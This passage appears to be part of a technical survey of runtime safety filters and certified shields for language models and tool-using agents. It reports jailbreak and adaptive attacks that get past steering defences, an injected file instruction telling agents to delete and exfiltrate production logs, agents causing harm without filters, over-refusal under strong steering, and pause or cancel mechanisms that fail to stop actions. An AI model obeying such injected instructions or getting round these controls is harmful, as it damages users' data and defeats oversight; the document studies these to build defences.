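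The size of the changes may explain some of this. BRT-Align picks the change with the highest predicted safety, not the smallest one that would suffice. For Qwen2-1.5B, the permitted change was larger than any state vector the researchers had measured in that model. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* that two changes of equal size can have very different effects on the next token, so they penalise a change by how much it alters the model's token probabilities.

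### What "reachability" means here

Karnik and Bansal define the backward reachable tube in the usual way, as the set of states from which no steering can prevent failure. But the value function they implement predicts what the model will write without steering. A negative value therefore means that the model is predicted to write offensive text if it isn't steered, and steering may still prevent this.

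For example, suppose the cart is 100 m from the wall and its task policy always holds a speed of 2 m/s. It needs 1 m to stop, so its true safety value is 99. An unsteered forecast would be negative, because the cart will eventually hit the wall if nobody brakes. A filter using this forecast would intervene 99 m too early, so it would not be least-restrictive.

The forecast can still support a filter. If the model would stay inoffensive without help, doing nothing is a safe fallback. A filter that always steered the model to a state from which this is true would work, much like model predictive shielding. But BRT-Align's forecast comes from a neural network, and its random search may find no safe state within reach. The forecast also covers a single path with no disturbance, so it leaves out the randomness in how most deployed models choose tokens.

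### Barrier functions for text

In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) replace the search with learned barrier functions. When the model's internal state breaks the barrier condition, a formula gives the correction directly, in about 2.4 milliseconds per corrected token on a small model. They tested it with prompts designed to trick four models into giving harmful answers. The share of successful attacks fell from 51% to 0.8% on Ministral-8B and from 19.5% to zero on Gemma-2-9b.

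Attacks that adapted to the defence did better, and still succeeded 53% of the time on Gemma-2-9b, down from 70%. Stronger steering made such attacks succeed less often on Qwen2-1.5B, but at the highest setting the model refused 77% of harmless prompts, compared with 28% without steering.

Tran and colleagues prove that their correction satisfies the barrier condition, but only for a simplified model of how the internal state changes from one token to the next. They acknowledge that the guarantee covers the internal state, not the text, and that it depends on the learned barrier capturing what people mean by harm. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) develops a related filter with a fixed safety margin. Its analysis requires a smooth safety score and a control input that can still influence it.

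### Does the prediction make agents safer?

Other researchers have built guardrails that use a language model to predict an action's consequences. *SafePred* (2026) describes one for agents that operate computers and reports safety rates above 97.6% on its benchmarks.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined where such gains come from by testing four newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini-3.7-Flash, with a similar predictor that could block actions. On digital office tasks, all four followed safety rules better, by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but three completed less of their work, and average token use per task rose more than sixfold. On simulated household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both safe and successful rose for Gemini but fell for the other three.

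They then altered the predictions. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, the rule-following score was 77 without predictions and 85 with the original ones. It rose to 89 when they replaced the explanations with irrelevant text and to 90 when they reversed the predictions, but the reversal also cut the task-completion score from 82 to 14. An agent that does very little breaks few rules, like a robot that freezes in a crowd. Some of the safety gain may therefore come from interrupting the agent rather than from foreseeing harm.

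Zhao and colleagues did not test ReGuard or BRT-Align, which learn from recorded outcomes or classifier scores. ReGuard also replaces rejected actions, so the agent cannot ignore the forecast. A similar check would still be useful for both systems. For BRT-Align, it could compare the steering with random changes of the same size.

### The missing guarantee

Neither system comes with a formal guarantee. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that statistical testing could add one after training. ReGuard also needs a simulator that shows the consequences of each action. Such a simulator is easy to build for a shopping cart but much harder to build for negotiating a contract or managing a company's files. BRT-Align needs only a classifier, but it cannot protect against harms the classifier misses, such as politely worded misinformation.

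Even with a perfect definition of harm, a filter can fail if its latent state leaves out something important. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) points out that several situations may each have a safe continuation but none in common. If a corridor turns left in one situation and right in another, a filter that cannot tell them apart has no action that is safe in both.

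Statistical guarantees also depend on the definition of harm. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) sets out to bound the probability of a harmful answer, as judged by an "oracle" that may be another language model or a human moderator. Harm can be easier to define for agents that use software tools, because deleting a protected file, for example, is a recordable event. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, compute a guarantee from logs of such events.

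## Certified filters for agents that use tools

Software agents that act through tools usually log every call and its result. Baheri and Wei use such logs to calculate a limit on the risk of harm. They can guarantee with 95% confidence, for example, that any language model behind the filter will cause harm in at most 5% of tasks. Engineers choose both percentages, the maximum number of calls in a task, and what counts as harm, such as deleting production data.

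### From a transcript to a finite model

The true state of a language-model agent is its whole transcript: every prompt, call and reply so far. Baheri and Wei summarise it with a few yes-or-no facts that engineers choose for the application. Their file-system test uses four, which give at most 16 states: whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it can write, whether it has confirmation for a change, and whether it has issued a destructive call.

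Tool calls become actions, such as reading, writing, deleting, sending and changing permissions. Another action, HALT, ends the task and hands control to a person. If an argument matters for safety, such as the path of the file to delete, engineers can split the tool into several actions. The filter is a shield that always allows HALT.

Unlike in the water-tank example, each action leads to its possible outcomes with unknown probabilities. Engineers list the possible outcomes, and a program estimates their probabilities by counting how often each one followed the action in the logs. The program uses a number of calls fixed in advance and discards the rest, because the agent's own choices could otherwise distort the estimates. For example, an agent that rereads a file until it receives confirmation always stops on a success.

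### Counting outcomes that never happened

Finite logs can mislead, so the program widens each estimate to a *confidence set*, which contains all the probabilities that remain plausible. Its radius is

β = √((2/n) ln((2^k − 2)R/δ)),

where n is the number of logged calls used, k is the number of possible outcomes and R is the number of state–action pairs. The chance that any of the sets misses the true probabilities is at most δ.

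With n = 4,000, k = 2, R = 100 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(2 × 100/0.05) = ln 4,000 = 8.29, so β = √(2 × 8.29/4,000) = 0.064. This radius limits the combined size of the errors in the two estimated probabilities. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the two errors are equal in size and each is at most β/2. An outcome that never occurred in 4,000 calls therefore still counts as having a probability of up to 3.2% per call.

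This is very cautious. For an outcome with no occurrences, an exact calculation with the same n, R and δ would give about 0.19%. The general formula is looser because it has to work for probabilities of any size.

If the logs contain fewer than n examples of a pair, the program allows any probabilities for that pair's possible outcomes. An untried action then counts as certain to cause harm if harm is on its list of possible outcomes.

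### The worst agent and the worst probabilities

The program calculates r_k(s), an upper limit on the probability of harm within the next k calls from state s:

r_k(s) = max_a max_q Σ q(s′) r_{k−1}(s′).

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The risk is 1 in harmful states and 0 after HALT. The inner maximum is over the probabilities q in the confidence set, and the outer one is over the actions a that the filter allows, so the result is the risk under the most dangerous choice of both. This assumes that the agent, like the pursuer, tries to cause harm, whereas the controller in the Isaacs recursion tries to stay safe.

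If an agent repeats a call that has up to a 3.2% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one call causes harm rises to as much as 6.3% for two calls and 28% for ten. To bring that limit below 5% for ten calls, engineers would need about 158,000 logged examples instead of 4,000.

The program starts by allowing every action. While the risk at the starting state exceeds the budget, it forbids one action in one state at a time. It favours removals that reduce the risk most relative to how often the task needs the action, and it tries to keep the goal reachable. It always ends with a filter that meets the budget, because allowing only HALT gives a calculated risk of zero.

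Here the risk limit covers the whole task, whatever actions the agent chooses, whereas some of the probabilistic shields described earlier let small permitted risks add up.

### Why the model can change

The certificate remains valid when developers replace the language model, because the calculation covers every way of choosing among the allowed actions, whether the model is careless, clever or under an attacker's influence. The probabilities describe how the environment responds to an action, and that response doesn't depend on which model chose it. For example, a file system deletes a file in the same way whichever model sends the command.

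The certificate also covers an agent that reacts to being blocked. Blocking a call changes what the agent proposes next, so recordings of an unfiltered agent may not predict how safe it will be with a filter. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) ran 389 tasks with and without a filter. 29 attacks succeeded only without it, but 22 others succeeded only with it.

### Tests on a grid and a file system

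Baheri and Wei first used a 7 × 7 grid with a forbidden block in the middle, where they knew the true probabilities. An agent had up to 16 moves to cross from corner to corner, and each move had a 16% chance of slipping. Without a filter, the worst possible agent entered the block almost every time. The program used 12,000 logged runs to build a filter with a certified risk of 7.2%, within the 10% budget. The filter's true worst-case risk was 0.9%.

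When the process was repeated with 100 separate sets of logs at each of two sizes, the true risk stayed below the certified limit every time. But the filter from the first test forbade about half of all state–action pairs. It would have forbidden about a quarter if it could have used the discarded samples.

In the file-system test, the agent had to get confirmation and then make an authorised change to production files. It could cause harm by gaining write access before confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending data out. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a competent scripted agent that never did either.

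A *plug-in* shield, which treats the estimated probabilities as exact, gave the unseen hazards a probability of zero. It certified zero risk and blocked nothing, and an adversarial agent caused harm in all 200 repetitions of the test. The robust filter also certified zero risk, but it blocked 4 of the 96 state–action pairs, and the adversarial agent caused no harm. A simpler rule that blocked any pair seen fewer than ten times was equally safe but blocked 77 of them.

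The robust filter's zero means that the remaining actions have no listed path to harm. Statistics alone could not produce it, because any outcome listed as possible would count for a few percent. In this test, the guarantee therefore depends mainly on whether the engineers listed every possible outcome.

### Seven controllers behind one filter

Baheri and Wei next put the scripted agent and three Qwen2.5 language models behind the same filter, running each language model at two randomness settings. Each of the seven controllers completed 150 runs. In 39 of these, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. If the filter blocked a call, the model could try again, and the fourth refusal in a row ended the task. The results for the language models at the lower randomness setting were as follows:

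| Model | Harm without filter | Harm with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

None of the controllers caused harm in the 1,050 filtered runs. The 3-billion-parameter model completed more tasks with the filter than without it, because when the filter blocked it, it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model always began with a forbidden request for write access and never finished a task.

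These models are tiny by current standards. The proof would still hold for a more capable model, but that model might find a harmful use of an allowed action that the engineers' facts do not cover. The test could not reveal this, because its models chose from a short list of tool names in a sandbox with a few known hazards.

### When the facts leave something out

The certificate assumes that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current facts and action, not on the rest of the transcript. This is realistic for a narrow tool with few settings. The assumption fails if the filter tracks only whether an agent has exceeded a spending cap, because the chance that the next payment will push spending over the cap depends on the total so far. Engineers can fix this by treating payments that would exceed the cap as a separate action.

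Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined three common agent frameworks and found that they restrict which tools an agent can use but do not, by default, authorise the values in each call. With one framework's default settings, an unauthorised payout went through. Checking the values may not be enough either. *AGATE* (2026) describes a supposed "deployment check" value in a public internet record that is really a server's secret credential. To block this, a filter has to track where each value came from.

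If an important fact is missing, the true risk can exceed the certified limit. Engineers can allow for a declared amount of dependence on history, but the risk margin this requires grows with the length of the task. If history can shift one percentage point of probability between outcomes on each call, a ten-call task needs a margin of up to ten percentage points.

Baheri and Wei also test the assumption by checking whether the previous state still helps predict the next one. When they removed the confirmation fact, the test detected a problem in four of seven pairs. The test can show that a set of facts is inadequate, but it cannot prove that a set is sufficient or check actions missing from the logs.

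Some facts require judgement, such as whether an email contains personal information. Ray tested 23 models as judges of whether instructions were harmful. To guarantee that at most 5% of violations got through, every judge had to block every instruction. This was unavoidable because each calibration used only about 17 harmful examples, and this type of guarantee needs at least 19 for a 5% limit. With a 10% limit, one of the better judges still blocked 78% of harmless instructions.

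### When harm can be undone

In the model, harm is permanent. This fits a sent email or a leaked password, but a deleted file can be restored from a good backup. When harm can be undone, the certificate is still a valid limit on the chance that harm ever occurs, but the filter may be stricter than necessary.

Under this assumption, all harm counts equally and the calculation ends at the first harmful event, so it gives the filter no basis for preventing a second deletion after the first. Engineers who care about the extent of the damage would need several levels of harm.

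Filters can also delay irreversible effects. *Cordon* (2026) describes a system that holds them back until it can check the whole task. For example, an email could wait in a queue while the agent finishes its work.

### When stopping is dangerous

The calculation assigns zero risk to HALT. This is reasonable for an agent that has only read files, but wrong for one already in danger, like ReGuard's car heading towards an obstacle. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that turns on the stove and then leaves the kitchen to fetch a parcel. Stopping the robot at the front door leaves the stove on, which could start a fire, but the certificate would still count this outcome as safe.

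Stopping can also do harm in software, for example by leaving a customer worse off when an agent has taken their payment but not placed the order. Ray proves that a filter that decides on each action before it happens cannot enforce the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. Such a filter can block a payment, but it cannot make a later confirmation happen.

Engineers could give HALT its own outcomes and risks in each state. Allowing only HALT might then be too dangerous, so there would be no guarantee that any filter meets the budget. Engineers would need a fallback that reaches a safe state before stopping, for example by turning off the stove, and a way to confirm that it works. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) checks an agent's plan against the rules before the agent starts, and uses the plan to guide the agent after blocking an action. Its agents completed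 1.7 times as many tasks as those protected by the best competing methods, without breaking the rules.

Stopping can also fail in practice. An industrial robot's protective stop must meet reliability requirements, but agent software often has no equivalent. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks, five of which can pause for human approval before an action. In all five, pausing one action did not stop another that had started alongside it. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with live models. In a benchmark of more ordinary tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the flaw did not appear.

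Cancelling a task has similar problems. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports that a command marked as aborted kept running for about 30 seconds and completed its effect. *Airlock* (2026) quotes a widely used agent protocol under which the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work". Khan's remedy is a separate gate that every external effect must pass through. The gate blocked all the measured violations and added about a millisecond per change.

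### When the environment reacts to the agent

The certificate also assumes that the same action has the same outcome probabilities whichever model takes it. Files and databases usually behave this way, but websites may not. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that about one in five sites refused visitors that identified themselves as AI agents, and most of these refusals disappeared when the agent claimed to be a browser. Logs from an agent that poses as a browser would therefore be unreliable for predicting what happens to one that identifies itself.

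People may also respond differently to a different model. If a manager must confirm each change, a more persuasive model may get confirmation more often than the one in the logs. The old probabilities would then be wrong, and engineers would need new logs before changing the model. A certificate that depends only on which outcomes are possible, as in the file-system test, would remain valid if the lists of possible outcomes were still correct.

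### Rules for known hazards

A simpler approach is to write the rules directly. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a family member, the filter asks the user to approve. The filter can also stop the agent, substitute a predefined action or tell the model to reconsider.

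Handwritten rules stopped over 90% of unsafe code and prevented every violation in eight driving scenarios. They also blocked all hazardous household tasks, while the completion rate for safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule took a few milliseconds. But the researchers had written the rules from detailed descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results mainly show that rules can stop hazards people have already identified.

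Rules written by OpenAI's o1 language model caught 87% of risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some rules were too narrow, such as one that protected only the configuration files named in its examples. Another was too broad and banned pouring altogether, so the robot could not water a plant.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that attackers can combine calls that each look harmless into a violation, and that AgentSpec evaluates its conditions on individual tool calls. A rule's author can include the agent's history in a condition, but must first work out which sequences are dangerous. Baheri and Wei's program calculates these sequences, provided the model includes the relevant facts.

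### Forecasting the agent's behaviour

ProbGuard, earlier called Pro2Guard, also summarises the state with yes-or-no facts and estimates probabilities from recorded runs. But its probabilities include the agent's own choices, so it forecasts what this particular agent will probably do. When the predicted chance of staying safe falls below a threshold, it either stops the agent or adds a warning to the prompt. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested it on household tasks with GPT-4o-mini:

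| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent early prevented most unsafe runs but also most of the useful work. Warnings preserved more of the work, but the agent could ignore them.

In driving tests with a conventional self-driving system, ProbGuard predicted every violation. At a threshold of 0.3, the average warning time ranged from 0.01 to 15.8 seconds depending on the scenario, with no false alarms. At 0.7, the average warning time reached 38.7 seconds, but ProbGuard raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

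ProbGuard derives a statistical guarantee for its forecasts but uses only 30 recorded runs per scenario. The guarantee would need at least 185 runs for driving and 530 for household tasks, and sometimes far more. A new language model would also behave differently, so developers would need to record new runs. Baheri and Wei avoid this by assuming the worst about the agent, but that assumption can rule out actions that a particular model would never misuse.

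### Agents with too much access

Koch (2026) argues in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* that run-time filtering alone usually cannot make an agent safe if it has broad access to tools. In a possible example, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality show's new season (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. If it had lacked permission to delete the files, it could not have made this mistake, even without a filter.

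Baheri and Wei's test is consistent with Koch, even though their filter protected production files from agents that had the tools to delete them. Each additional fact can double the number of states, so with 20 facts and 50 tools there could be over 50 million state–action pairs, and most would lack enough logged examples. Removing a dangerous tool also removes every pair that involves it, and the protection holds even if the filter fails.

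Koch uses the example of a purchasing agent to show where different controls belong. The agent's credentials should limit it to purchasing systems from the start. A filter can then check that a supplier is on the approved list and require human approval for orders over an illustrative limit of €5,000. Whether the agent ranks suppliers fairly is too open a question for an automatic rule, so audits and human review are needed. Koch proposes this as a design method and has not tested it.

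Permissions are too coarse to replace the filter. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that cloud providers can control which services an agent may call, but this does not establish that a particular call is authorised for the user's task.

All of an agent's actions on outside systems also need to pass through the filter. In *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, He and Yu (2026) let the model propose changes but not make them. A separate system checks the changes and carries them out. Their prototype for cloud infrastructure prevented all unsafe actions in its benchmark and added a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds. The guarantees assume that no change bypasses this system, so they would not cover an agent that could bypass it with a second set of credentials.

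### Layered assurance

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, make a more general case for combining controls. They argue that no single check can establish safety because the necessary information becomes available at different times. A system can check a plan against the user's wishes and the rules before acting. It can tell whether it is inside its operational design domain only after observing its surroundings, and it can check that its motion stays safe only while moving.

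In one example, a care robot must visit three rooms and bring water if needed. The first layer rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours. The second blocks a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way and lowers the speed limit in a dim corridor. The third controls the robot's movement. Each layer relies on the guarantee of the one before it.

Each layer covers a different kind of failure, so one can't make up for another, and all three must work. If each meets its guarantee with a probability of 99%, the chance that all three do may be as low as 97%. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that a single program could run all three checks, but it would still need three separate stages.

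They also object that shields require known transition probabilities, which are not available for the environments of language-model agents. Baheri and Wei partly answer this by estimating the probabilities from logs, though engineers must still list the possible outcomes. Bensalem and colleagues also leave open how to calculate reliable limits from runs whose steps depend on one another. Baheri and Wei's fixed sample sizes address this problem for one layer with finitely many states. Two other problems on Bensalem and colleagues' list remain: how to keep a guarantee valid as conditions change and how to extend it to several agents working together.
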